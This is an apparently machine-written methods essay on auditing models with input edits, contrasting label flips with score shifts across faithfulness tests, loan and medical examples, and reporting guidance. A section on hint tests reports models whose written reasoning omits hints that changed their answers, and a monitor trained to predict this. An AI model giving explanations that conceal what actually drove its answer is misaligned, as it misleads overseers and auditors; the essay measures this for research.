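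Outcomes measured in money avoid the threshold problem because every shift changes the amount. Neumark notes that measuring discrimination is simpler in studies of continuous outcomes such as quoted prices. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with identical work history, education and skills. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

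The versions also differed in descriptive wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, so gender labels alone do not account for the salary gap. When both versions of 300 résumés used the same wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models given the role of an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four given the role of a senior expert.

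## Tests of model explanations that rely on flips

Language models can also explain their decisions in words, and reliable explanations would save an auditor much of the work of editing inputs. But a model could reject an applicant because of her name and cite a gap in her work history instead. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what influenced the answer. They test this by editing the input and checking whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the edit. Most of these tests count only flips, so marginal flips can distort the results.

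### The Counterfactual Test

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced the Counterfactual Test. One of their datasets, e-SNLI, gives a model two sentences and asks whether the first implies the second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The model also writes a short explanation of its answer. The test has four steps:

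1. Insert a word into the input, such as an adjective before a noun.
2. Run the model again, and keep the insertion only if the label changes.
3. Check whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word.
4. If it doesn't, count the explanation as unfaithful.

In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicted "neutral". Adding "blue" before "suit" in the second sentence changed the prediction to "contradiction", but the model's explanation, that a man is not a tall person, was about height rather than colour.

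Atanasova and colleagues tried 16 random words on each input and trained a second model to propose words that would change the label. Combining both methods, they found an unfaithful explanation for 31% to 59% of inputs, depending on the model and dataset. They warn that these figures are not overall rates of unfaithfulness, partly because they depend on how well the search finds words that flip the label.

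The search also favours inputs near the threshold, because one marginal flip is enough to include an input in the count. Random words alone flipped the label of 34% to 52% of inputs. A rate in this range is possible even if each word rarely flips the label. If each word had a 3% chance of doing so, independently of the others, 16 attempts would flip 39% of inputs.

A flip also doesn't prove that the model based its new answer on the inserted word. Atanasova and colleagues note that an insertion might draw the model's attention to another part of the text, and an explanation about that part could then be accurate. They assume that such cases are rare and that the explanation should mention the inserted word anyway. Later work still uses the test in this form. For example, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) applies it with 20 insertions per input.

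### Words that the test mislabels

The table shows an invented example of the test with two labels and a threshold of 0.5. Each word goes into a different input.

| Inserted word | Score before and after | Size of shift | Label | Explanation mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "quietly" | 0.49 to 0.52 | 0.03 | flips | no |
| "wooden" | 0.03 to 0.45 | 0.42 | stays | no |
| "sleeping" | 0.05 to 0.90 | 0.85 | flips | yes |
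| "small" | 0.20 to 0.21 | 0.01 | stays | yes |

Two words flip the label, and one of them, "quietly", is missing from its explanation, so the test reports 50% unfaithfulness even though "quietly" barely moved the score. The omission of "wooden" is more serious, since that word moved the score 14 times as far, but the test doesn't count it because the label stayed the same. Siegel and colleagues illustrated this flaw in 2024 with an example of a shift from 49% to 51%.

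They also pointed out that a model can get a perfect score of 0% unfaithfulness by repeating the whole input as its explanation, since the explanation then always mentions the inserted word. Such an explanation is useless because it doesn't distinguish the words that mattered from the rest.

### The Correlational Counterfactual Test

Siegel and colleagues proposed the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) to fix both flaws. It measures a word's impact by the total variation distance between the model's predictions before and after the insertion, and correlates this impact with whether the explanation mentions the word. Because a mention is either present or absent, the correlation simplifies to

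$$\mathrm{CCT} = \frac{\bar{d}_{M} - \bar{d}_{\neg M}}{\sigma_d}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $\bar{d}_M$ is the average impact of the words that the explanations mention, $\bar{d}_{\neg M}$ is the average for the words they leave out, $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of all the impacts, and $p$ is the share of words mentioned. The result lies between −1 and 1. In the invented example, the averages are 0.43 and 0.225, which gives a CCT of 0.30.

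Explanations that mention nearly every word, regardless of its impact, score close to zero. (If they mention literally every word, there is no second group to compare and the correlation is undefined.)

The original experiment tested three sizes of Llama 2 on three datasets: e-SNLI, ECQA (commonsense questions with five options), and ComVE (picking which of two sentences violates common sense). Each prompt contained 20 solved examples with human-written explanations. For each input, the researchers generated 80 random insertions and kept the 20% that another language model judged most sensible. The table gives the results for the largest model, Llama 2 70B, when it answered before explaining.

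| Dataset | Unfaithful on the Counterfactual Test | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA has the best result on the flip-based test and the worst on the correlational one. The model's explanations on ECQA usually mention the words that flip the label, but they also mention most other inserted words. The human-written explanations in ECQA explain why the right answer is right and why each wrong one is wrong, and the model imitates their length and detail.

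### Which flaw causes the difference

The CCT makes two changes. It measures impact on a continuous scale, and it penalises explanations for mentioning words with little impact. Either change could explain the reversal between ECQA and e-SNLI. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to separate them with the phi-CCT, which is the correlation between mentioning a word and the word flipping the label. The phi-CCT makes the second change but still counts only flips.

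The phi-CCT agrees very well with the CCT even though it ignores the size of the shift, so that omission is not the main problem with the original test. The study covers 75 models, 68 of them with open weights. Across many combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the phi-CCT predicted the CCT with an $R^2$ of 0.92, meaning that it accounted for 92% of the variation. The original test's $R^2$ was 0.09.

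The unusual result for ECQA therefore probably comes mostly from explanations that mention too much, rather than from marginal flips. This is an inference, because the 2025 study used newer models than Llama 2. The criticism that flips ignore the size of the shift is correct in principle, but accounting for size made little difference to the overall scores in these experiments.

### Why flips were nearly enough

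Most random insertions hardly changed the model's predictions, and few had an intermediate effect. When the label flipped, the shift in probability was often large. In one of Siegel and colleagues' examples, inserting "greyish" to describe a building raised the probability of "entailment" from 0.2% to 93.8%, and the explanation didn't mention the word. Counting this explanation as unfaithful seems reasonable on either measure.

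Because so few insertions have an intermediate impact, whether the label flips is a good substitute for the size of the impact. Suppose that, of 1,000 insertions, 930 have an impact of 0.01 and never flip the label, 50 have an impact of 0.95 and always flip it, and 20 have an impact of 0.30 and flip it half the time. The correlation between impact and flipping is 0.95, even though flips are uninformative for the 20 insertions with an impact of 0.30.

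This works even without training models to follow instructions, which tends to push their probabilities toward 0 or 1. The $R^2$ was 0.94 for models without such training and 0.92 for models with it. Asking for the explanation before the answer makes predictions more confident, which leaves even fewer intermediate cases.

The substitution would fail on a set of borderline inputs. Suppose every input scores within 0.01 of the threshold, and each word shifts the score by either 0.02 or 0.30, toward the threshold half the time. Words with the smaller shift would then flip the label as often as words with the larger one, which is half the time. If the explanations mention exactly the words with the larger shift, the CCT is 1, but the phi-CCT is 0.

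It would also fail for edits with small but consistent effects, such as the gender swaps in professional biographies, which would produce too few flips to correlate with anything. An $R^2$ between average scores also doesn't validate the verdict on any single explanation. Siegel and colleagues recommend replacing the CCT with the phi-CCT, but say that probabilities still help show whether an individual decision was confident or borderline.

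Neither measure detects redundant reasons, so an explanation loses credit for mentioning one even if the model used it.

### Correlation depends on how common flips are

Correlations have a weakness of their own, which Siegel and colleagues analyse by treating the explanation as a classifier of words. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of label-flipping words that the explanations mention, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other words that they mention. If $k$ is the number of insertions that flip the label divided by the number that don't, then

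$$\text{phi-CCT} = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})}{\sqrt{(k\,\mathrm{TPR} + \mathrm{FPR})\,\bigl(k(1-\mathrm{TPR}) + 1 - \mathrm{FPR}\bigr)}}$$

The score therefore depends on how often insertions flip the label, which depends mostly on the words and inputs the researchers chose. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions flipped the label of Qwen 2.5 72B. The table compares that rate with 50% for two invented styles of explanation.

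| Style | TPR | FPR | phi-CCT if 50% flip | phi-CCT if 1.4% flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 80% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Brief | 40% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The detailed style scores slightly higher when flips are common, but less than half as high when they are rare. When flips are rare, nearly all insertions are irrelevant, so mentioning irrelevant words lowers the score much more than missing relevant ones does. The same thing happened with real explanations from Qwen 2.5 72B, which appeared more faithful on both the CCT and the phi-CCT when the prompt asked for concise explanations rather than comprehensive ones.

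Siegel and colleagues propose the F-AUROC to avoid this. They ask the model for explanations at several levels of detail, plot the TPR against the FPR for each level, and measure the area under the outer boundary of the points. The area is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to flips and 1 if, at some level of detail, the explanations mention every word that flips the prediction and no others. If the two styles in the table came from one model, its F-AUROC would be 0.80 at either flip rate.

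Within each model family, larger models had a higher F-AUROC. The measure needs only the model's text, so it also works for commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. It doesn't depend on how many insertions flip the label, but it still depends on whether those flips reflect large or marginal effects. If half the flips are marginal, and explanations reasonably leave those words out, the TPR still falls.

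### Hints at the answer

Another kind of test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question and checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions using it. Chen and colleagues published an influential version in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed a model's answer in that study, the model's reasoning mentioned using the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

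Young applied the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models, using 498 four-option questions. One kind attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, and another presented the answer as coming from a stolen answer key. Each hint pointed to a wrong option chosen at random. Young ran each model on each question once without a hint and once with each hint, and counted a hint as influential if the answer changed to the hinted option. With the five kinds of hint that add text, this happened 10,276 times, and the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases.

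Counting only changes to the hinted option excludes many chance changes, but some random changes will land on that option too. Changes to the other options help to estimate how many. Let $p$ be the share of runs that switch to the hinted answer, and $q$ the share that switch between two answers that were not hinted. With $n$ options, a chance switch away from an answer that was not hinted has $n-2$ other places to go besides the hinted one. If chance switches are spread evenly, the share of switches to the hinted answer that the hint caused is

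$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}$$

For example, if 30% of runs switch to the hinted answer and a total of 4% switch to the two other options, about 2% probably reached the hinted answer by chance, so $\alpha$ is 93%. Dividing the raw acknowledgement rate by $\alpha$ gives a corrected rate, assuming the reasoning never acknowledges a hint after a chance switch. Chance switches may not be spread evenly, though, because runs switch to a close runner-up more often than to an implausible option.

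The correction matters most for hints that rarely work. In Young's data, telling a model that it had chosen a certain answer in an earlier conversation was influential in about 11% of runs, and models acknowledged the hint in 35.5% of those. The stolen answer key was influential in about 54% of runs and acknowledged in 79.4% of those. If 2% of all runs had switched to the hinted answer by chance, the corrected acknowledgment rates would be about 43% and 82%, so the gap would narrow only from about 44 to 39 percentage points.

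Errors in judging whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint can be larger than those from chance switches. For hints that cite a professor, a language-model judge found acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases, while a method that started with keywords found it in 97.3%. According to *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), one reason keywords can mislead is that a model may mention the hint only when it checks its final answer, without having used it in the reasoning.

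Correcting for chance doesn't remove marginal flips, in which a hint can tip a model that was nearly undecided. Reasoning that omits such a hint is less misleading than reasoning that omits the main cause of the answer. Repeated runs can distinguish the two cases. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) placed hints inside the model's own reasoning and generated 100 answers with and without them. For DeepSeek-R1, the strongest hints reduced how often a particular item appeared in the answer by a median of 88 percentage points, which is too large a drop to come from a small effect on a nearly undecided model.

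Some researchers simplify the test by using questions with only two options. Hase and Potts (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, where they trained models to write reasoning from which another model, the monitor, could predict whether the answer would change without the hint. They used two options so that every switch would be either toward the hint or away from it. But without a third option to reveal chance switches, estimating how often they happen takes repeated runs.

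The hints kept for testing flipped only 16% of answers in one experiment, so a monitor that always predicted "no change" would be right 84% of the time. The monitor is therefore scored by $\sqrt{\mathrm{TPR}\,(1-\mathrm{FPR})}$, which gives a constant prediction zero. Like the F-AUROC, this score doesn't depend directly on how common flips are. Training improved the monitor by about 35 points. Marginal flips are unlikely to explain this gain, since they make prediction harder both before and after training. The gain was only 2 points when the test used more general changes to the question instead of hints.

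### How other 2026 studies measure impact

Marginal flips could affect the finding in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) that faithfulness increases with model size. The researchers asked ten models to edit a text as little as possible so that the model's own label would change, and defined faithfulness as the share of edits that succeeded. That share rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Differences in margins could strengthen or weaken this trend. If larger models are more confident on these texts, for instance, their edits had to shift the score further to succeed.

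The conclusion about prompting is more at risk. When a model first had to identify the evidence for its answer and then edit that evidence, its edits were smaller and closer to what people had marked as important, but they flipped the label less often. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that these edits reflect the model's decision process less well. But smaller edits may move the score less, so an edit that targets the right evidence can fail by stopping just short of the threshold when a broader rewrite would cross it. Comparing the score shifts of edits of similar size would help decide between the two interpretations.

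In some tests, marginal flips make explanations look more faithful. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) measured faithfulness by rewriting an explanation to support a different answer and showing the new version to the model with the original question. If the model switches to that answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. A nearly undecided model will switch easily, so its explanations count as faithful more often, whether or not they are accurate.

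Dhaini and colleagues compared this with a second measure that averages three scores, one of which is also based on answer changes. The two measures gave different labels to about half the explanations. Some difference is inevitable, because the second measure labels only the top quarter of explanations as faithful. If the first labelled three quarters as faithful, the two would differ on at least half. The disagreement is still a good reason not to rely on either measure alone.

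In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict its answers. They gave 18 models descriptions of real cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and then similar cases that differed in one or two features. Other models predicted the second answer with and without seeing the explanation of the first. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model.

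Each model answered each case only once, so an undecided model might give a different answer on another run, which no explanation could make reliably predictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect by running two models repeatedly. Even a predictor that always picked each model's most likely answer could have removed only 77.8% of the errors for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. With the explanations, the reductions were 35.6% and 34.9%. Unstable answers therefore account for about a third of the shortfall from 100% for Qwen and a seventh for Gemma. The main conclusion that explanations help still holds, because unstable answers make prediction harder with or without the explanation.

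Individual examples are weaker evidence. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it avoided taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. This looks like a hidden preference about gender, but the model might also be nearly undecided between two groups of equal size. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, which makes pure chance less likely. Repeating both versions many times would show how strong the preference is.

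The system in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) finds unexpected behaviour in a model, edits the prompt, and compares how often the behaviour occurs in 30 responses to each version. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30.

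An edit counts as effective if it changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change is 15 points or less. With 30 responses per version, the standard error of the difference is at most about 13 points, so chance alone will almost never produce a 50-point change. A true change of that size also requires a log-odds shift of at least 2.2 (from 25% to 75%), so an edit that only slightly shifts a near-tie can't qualify. The ineffective group can still include edits with large log-odds shifts, since a fall from 99% to 85% is only 14 points but a shift of 2.9 in log-odds.

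Karvonen and colleagues used these edits to test three tools that read a model's internal activations, and found that none helped another model predict which edits would be effective. Marginal flips probably don't explain this negative result, because the design excludes nearly all of them. It also excludes every edit that changed the rate by between 15 and 50 points, so the result applies only to edits with a clear effect or almost none.

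## Reading one flip, step by step

Suppose a lender's model rejects a loan application but approves it after someone adds one sentence. To judge how much the sentence affects the model's decision, an auditor needs the margin, the score shift, the shifts that harmless edits of the same application produce, and the attribution of the added sentence. Each of these can mislead alone, so it is safer to collect all four before describing the effect.

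### Six steps

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record both scores | The original input and the edited input | Two unrounded scores |
| 2. Compute margin and shift | The two scores and the threshold | The signed margin and signed shift, both in log-odds |
| 3. Compare with benign edits | The shift, and the shifts from about 20 or more harmless edits of the same input | Whether the shift is outside the benign range, and how often harmless edits flip the label |
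| 4. Compare with the attribution | The shift and the edited feature's attribution | The part of the shift that the attribution leaves unexplained |
| 5. Try nearby thresholds | The two scores and a range of plausible thresholds | The thresholds at which the label flips |
| 6. Describe the effect | The results of steps 2 to 5 | A verdict, with the standard behind it |

Step 1 needs unrounded scores because, when scores are rounded to two decimals, a fall from 0.97 to 0.96 could be a shift of anywhere from 0 to −0.61 log-odds.

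Step 3 requires no assumption about the distribution of benign shifts. If the edit is also benign, there is a 1 in 20 chance that its shift is larger than those of all 19 benign edits. In step 4, the attribution needs a baseline other than the original input, or it will match the shift by construction.

Step 5 takes no further runs, because the label flips at every threshold above the lower score and up to the higher one. The thresholds worth checking are those that people might reasonably use. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% to choose more extensive surgery, but discussions with clinicians from several countries gave a range of 5% to 40%. An edit that raises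 a patient's estimated risk from 8% to 12% flips the decision in only a small part of that range, while one that raises it from 3% to 50% flips the decision at every threshold in the range.

### Six edits to loan applications

In this invented example, the score is the estimated probability that an applicant will repay, and the lender approves at 0.5 or above. Each edit adds one sentence to a different application. Harmless rewordings of each application shift the log-odds by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so 95% of them shift it by at most about 0.6 in either direction. Margins, shifts and attributions are in log-odds.

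| Added sentence | Score | Margin | Shift | Flip | Attribution | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a bicycle | 0.48 to 0.52 | −0.08 | +0.16 | yes | 0.1 | Marginal flip |
| Has a guarantor | 0.02 to 0.45 | −3.89 | +3.69 | no | 3.5 | Large effect without a flip |
| Repaid two earlier loans | 0.05 to 0.90 | −2.94 | +5.14 | yes | 4.9 | Large effect |
| Has a permanent job | 0.48 to 0.95 | −0.08 | +3.02 | yes | 2.8 | Large effect on a borderline case |
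| Prefers email | 0.97 to 0.96 | +3.48 | −0.30 | no | −0.2 | No detectable effect |
| Moved house last year | 0.40 to 0.60 | −0.41 | +0.81 | yes | 0.1 | Unusual shift, cause unclear |

The guarantor multiplies the odds of repayment by 40, a shift about 12 times the benign standard deviation, and the attribution is consistent with this shift. An auditor who recorded only decisions would conclude that a guarantor makes no difference. The lender would have approved this applicant at a threshold of 0.45.

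The bicycle and the permanent job were added to applications with the same starting score, and both flipped the decision. Neither flip is strong evidence by itself, because about 39% of harmless rewordings would also have raised a score from 0.48 to at least 0.5. But the bicycle's shift is well within the benign range, while the job's is ten times the benign standard deviation. An auditor who discarded every flip near the threshold would miss the job's large effect. Trying other thresholds also distinguishes the two edits, since the bicycle flips the decision only at thresholds up to 0.52 and the job does so up to 0.95.

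The moving-house edit is the hardest case. Its shift of 0.81 is outside the benign range, but the attribution accounts for only 0.1 of it. The remaining 0.7 is more than a change of wording usually produces. For the other five edits, the shift and the attribution differ by less than 0.25.

Chance is one possible explanation. If benign shifts follow a normal distribution, only 0.7% of them are as large as 0.81, but an auditor who examines 100 harmless edits has an even chance of finding at least one. The benign standard deviation is also an estimate. If it came from 20 rewordings, its 95% interval runs from 0.23 to 0.44, and a shift of 0.81 would be unremarkable at the upper end.

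The auditor's best next step is to restate the fact in several other ways. If "changed address in the past year" and similar sentences shift the score by about 0.1 on average, the original sentence's shift came mostly from its wording. If they all shift it by about 0.8, the model responds to the move, and the attribution has probably missed an interaction with something else in the application. Until the auditor has run this test, they can report that the sentence raised the score by 0.81, but not that the move itself caused the increase.

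### Standards for a large effect

For the verdicts in the table, a shift is large if harmless edits rarely produce one of that size. Two other standards are reasonable. One is the shift divided by the standard deviation of the model's scores over ordinary inputs, and the other is what the shift changes in practice. The table applies all three to some of the loan edits, assuming the scores have a standard deviation of 5 log-odds.

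| Added sentence | Compared with benign edits | Share of the scores' standard deviation | Decision at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a bicycle | within the range | 0.03 | changes |
| Has a guarantor | far outside | 0.74 | stays the same |
| Moved house last year | just outside | 0.16 | changes |

By the practical standard, the bicycle matters and the guarantor doesn't, which reverses the order under the other two.

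Published results conflict in the same way. When Yang and colleagues swapped gender in biographies, the effect was clearly distinguishable from that of paraphrasing, but it was only about 3% of the standard deviation of the scores and flipped almost no predictions. On DiscrimEval, they found shifts up to twice as large that they could not distinguish from the effects of paraphrasing.

The comparison with benign edits also depends on whether the shift is measured on one input or averaged over many. A shift of 0.16 on a single application is well within a benign range of 0.6. But if mentioning a bicycle shifted the score by an average of 0.16 over 100 applications, with the same benign standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error would be 0.03, and the average would be more than five standard errors from zero. Mentioning a bicycle would then have a small but real effect in the applicant's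 favor, although it could not be detected from any single application.

The right standard depends on the purpose. An auditor can use benign edits to judge whether the effect is due to the edited feature, the spread of scores to compare features or models, and practical consequences to decide whether anyone should act. It is best to choose the standard before seeing the results.

Yashwant and colleagues' audit method for hiring software uses separate limits, set in advance, for the average score shift and the flip rate. An average shift of up to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 passes, and a larger one up to 0.05 calls for investigation. A flip rate of up to 5% passes, and a higher one up to 10% calls for investigation.

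Their design shows why both limits are useful. They rank each altered résumé only against others with the same alteration, and count a flip when a candidate enters or leaves the top ten. If the software took 0.04 off the score of everyone described as disabled, for example, their ranks would stay the same, so there would be no flips. The limit on the average shift would catch this penalty, which would make those candidates rank lower in a real pool of mixed applicants.

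### The case for judging by decisions

Deployed systems act on labels, so a person refused a loan because of a tiny shift in score has still been refused, and an applicant who scored 0.49 gets no more money than one who scored 0.05. On this view, measuring the effect in log-odds needs justification, since nobody outside the lender experiences them.

Evidence from lending suggests that refusals near the threshold can matter a lot. For *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2007) worked with a South African lender whose loan officers sorted rejected applications into clearly uncreditworthy and marginal ones. A computer then randomly selected some of the marginal applications for the officers to approve. The loans were small and expensive, with a median of $127 and an annual interest rate of 200%.

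Although these applicants were close calls for the lender, the decision made a substantial difference to their lives. Six to twelve months later, those selected for approval were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry than the other marginal applicants. They also reported more depression and stress. Officers approved only 53% of the applications they were told to approve, so the effect of actually receiving a loan was probably larger than these differences.

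Courts also look at outcomes. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had a right to an explanation of how the system had used her data to reach that result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in her data "would have led to a different result."

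That is close to asking which edits would flip the decision. But the judgment gives a credit profile as an example of a result, so a change in the score might count as well. "How far" also requires more than a yes or no, because the applicant needs to know how much her data would have to change.

Medical researchers have argued for counting threshold crossings too. When they add a new test to a risk model, they can count every patient whose predicted risk changes or only those who move to a different risk category. *Cohen's Kappa Coefficient as a Measure to Assess Classification Improvement* points out that most changes in predicted risk do not affect care, since doctors are unlikely to treat a patient differently over a change of 0.5%. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* says that tables of these moves are most useful when the categories are fixed in advance and guide treatment.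 It also recommends checking whether the changes are accurate, because a patient can move to the wrong category.

Flips are a natural measure when the edit should change the label. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise that a harmless picture and a harmless caption can be harmful together. They edited the caption or the picture to change the correct answer, so an ideal model would flip on every pair. In almost all their settings, the models flipped on fewer than half.

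They also counted the pairs on which both answers were correct, which never exceeded 35% on one dataset and 25% on the other. Some of the flips therefore went the wrong way, with the harmful version labeled "benign" and the benign one "harmful". Scores would help even here, by showing whether a model had responded to the change. If its estimate of harm falls from 0.95 to 0.55, it has responded, and a higher threshold might fix its answers. If the estimate stays at 0.95, the model needs better training.

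### Harm and strength of influence

These arguments show that flips measure something important, but not that they measure how strongly a model uses a feature. If the test inputs resemble the real ones, a flip rate measures how many people get a different decision, which depends on the model, the deployed threshold and the people who apply. The score shift is the better measure of how strongly the model uses a feature, because the flip rate would change if the lender moved its threshold and left the model alone.

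The distinction affects the remedy. If adding a bicycle gets an application approved, removing the model's sensitivity to bicycles would help little, since 39% of harmless rewordings have the same effect. The applicant's problem is that the decision is close to arbitrary, and the remedy might be a more stable model or human review of borderline cases. If the added sentence revealed the applicant's sex and caused as large a shift as the guarantor did (3.69), the model would need attention even though this applicant's decision stayed the same, because that shift would change the outcome for other applicants, and for this one at a lower threshold.

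How much harm a marginal flip does depends partly on whose interests the threshold reflects. Van Calster and colleagues explain that the 10% threshold for ovarian surgery treats the benefit of operating on a malignant tumour as nine times the harm of an unnecessary operation. If that harm is 1 unit, the expected value of operating on a patient with risk $p$ is

$$9p - (1-p) = 10p - 1$$

which is zero at the threshold. If a patient's true risk is 9% and an irrelevant edit raises the estimate to 11%, the resulting operation has an expected value of −0.1. If the true risk is 2%, it is −0.8. A flip from a small margin therefore costs a patient little in expectation, provided that the threshold weighs her own benefits and harms.

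A lender typically sets its threshold by weighing its own profits and losses, so at the threshold it is roughly indifferent between approving and refusing. The applicant usually isn't, as Karlan and Zinman's results suggest. A marginal flip involves a small score shift, but the decision may still be important to the applicant.

### What to report for one input

A report on a single flip should let readers check the verdict or apply another standard. It needs:

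- the original and edited inputs, both unrounded scores and the threshold
- the margin and the signed shift in log-odds, with the shift in percentage points as well
- the number and kind of benign edits, the spread of their shifts and the share that flipped the label
- the attribution, with its method and baseline
- the range of thresholds at which the label flips
- the verdict and the standard behind it.

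An auditor could report most of this in a few sentences. For the permanent job, they could write: "Adding the sentence raised the estimated probability of repayment from 0.48 to 0.95, a shift of 3.0 in log-odds. Harmless rewordings of this application rarely shift the log-odds by more than 0.6. The decision changed from refusal to approval, but the original decision was close, and 39% of the rewordings changed it too. The attribution of 2.8 is evidence that the job itself has a strong effect."

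### What to report for a dataset

Guidance from neighbouring fields covers much of what a dataset report needs. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, studies of medical tests should report the following under the STARD 2015 checklist: the test's intended use, the cutoff for a positive result, how missing data were handled, and confidence intervals for accuracy. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the disease, and a measure of whether using the model leads to better decisions. They keep this last measure separate from statistical performance, and an audit should similarly separate harm from strength of influence.

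Yang and colleagues recommend comparing edits to language-model prompts with matched paraphrases, and relying mainly on measures computed from each input's probabilities.

A report on flips over a dataset should therefore include:

- how the researchers chose the inputs, and whether they selected borderline cases
- the threshold and the definition of a flip
- the flip rate in each direction, for the edit and for benign edits
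- the mean signed shift and the mean absolute shift, for both kinds of edit
- the distribution of margins, and the flip rate within bands of margin
- the flip rate at other plausible thresholds.

Studies define a flip differently. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, for example, only a move toward one of the two patients counts as a flip.

Every rate and average needs a confidence interval, and the intervals are often much wider for flip rates. The same study estimated from pilot runs that 20 runs per condition would measure its larger mean shifts to within about 0.010 to 0.014. But a flip rate of 50% from 20 runs has a 95% interval from 30% to 70%.

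Sorting results into pass and fail adds another threshold, so a verdict can be as marginal as a flip. Yashwant and colleagues therefore print the raw value, the interval and the p-value beside every verdict. They also recommend rounding values before comparing them with a limit, because a computer can store 0.05 as a slightly larger number, turning a pass into a call for investigation.

Another number that is easy to compute is the flip rate divided by the mean total variation distance between the probabilities before and after the edit. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) calculated this ratio for compressed versions of a small decision model. The median was 0.92 for versions with rounded weights but 0.07 for versions with deleted layers, where the probabilities moved a long way but most decisions stayed the same. The six loan edits have a ratio of 2.0, since four of them flip the label and the probability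 moves by 0.33 on average. A ratio that high suggests that many inputs started near the threshold or that the edits mostly moved the probability toward it.

### Plotting shift against margin

A single plot can show most of these results. It has one point per input, with the margin before the edit on the horizontal axis and the signed shift on the vertical axis, both in log-odds. Along the diagonal line $d = -m$, the new score equals the threshold. Points above the line in the left half of the plot flipped to the positive label, and points below it in the right half flipped to the negative label.

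The last part of the plot is a horizontal band marking the benign range, which is −0.6 to 0.6 in the loan example. Marginal flips fall in two small triangles next to the origin, between the diagonal and the edge of the band, and the bicycle is in one of them. The guarantor is far above the band but just below the diagonal, so it is visibly a large effect that did not quite flip the prediction. The permanent job is high above the band, close to the vertical axis.

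Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, published a similar plot, with the margin after the edit on the vertical axis instead of the shift. They asked models yes-or-no questions about pictures, inserted an unrelated passage of text, and coloured each point by whether the answer changed. The points were close to a straight line. For the model LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a test of whether an object is in a picture, the line was

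$$m_{\text{after}} \approx 0.55\,m_{\text{before}} - 1.05$$

The unrelated text roughly halved the model's confidence and pushed it toward "no". The new margin is zero when the old margin is 1.9, so "yes" answers with margins between 0 and 1.9 tended to flip. Subtracting the old margin from both sides gives the line for a plot of the shift $d$ against the old margin $m$, $d \approx -0.45\,m - 1.05$.

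On MME, a broader set of questions, the line was almost the same, with a slope of 0.54 and an intercept of −1.08. But the text flipped 9.0% of the answers on MME and only 2.3% on POPE, probably because more MME answers started near the threshold, though the points were also somewhat more scattered around the line. A reader who saw only the flip rates could conclude that irrelevant text affects the model about four times as strongly on MME.

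Random variation can produce a downward slope in a plot of shift against margin. An input that scored unusually high partly because of its wording will tend to score lower after any rewording. If scores under two equivalent wordings have the same spread and a correlation of 0.9, the slope will be −0.1 even though neither wording has a systematic effect. Plotting the benign edits on the same axes in another colour shows how much of the slope comes from rewording alone.
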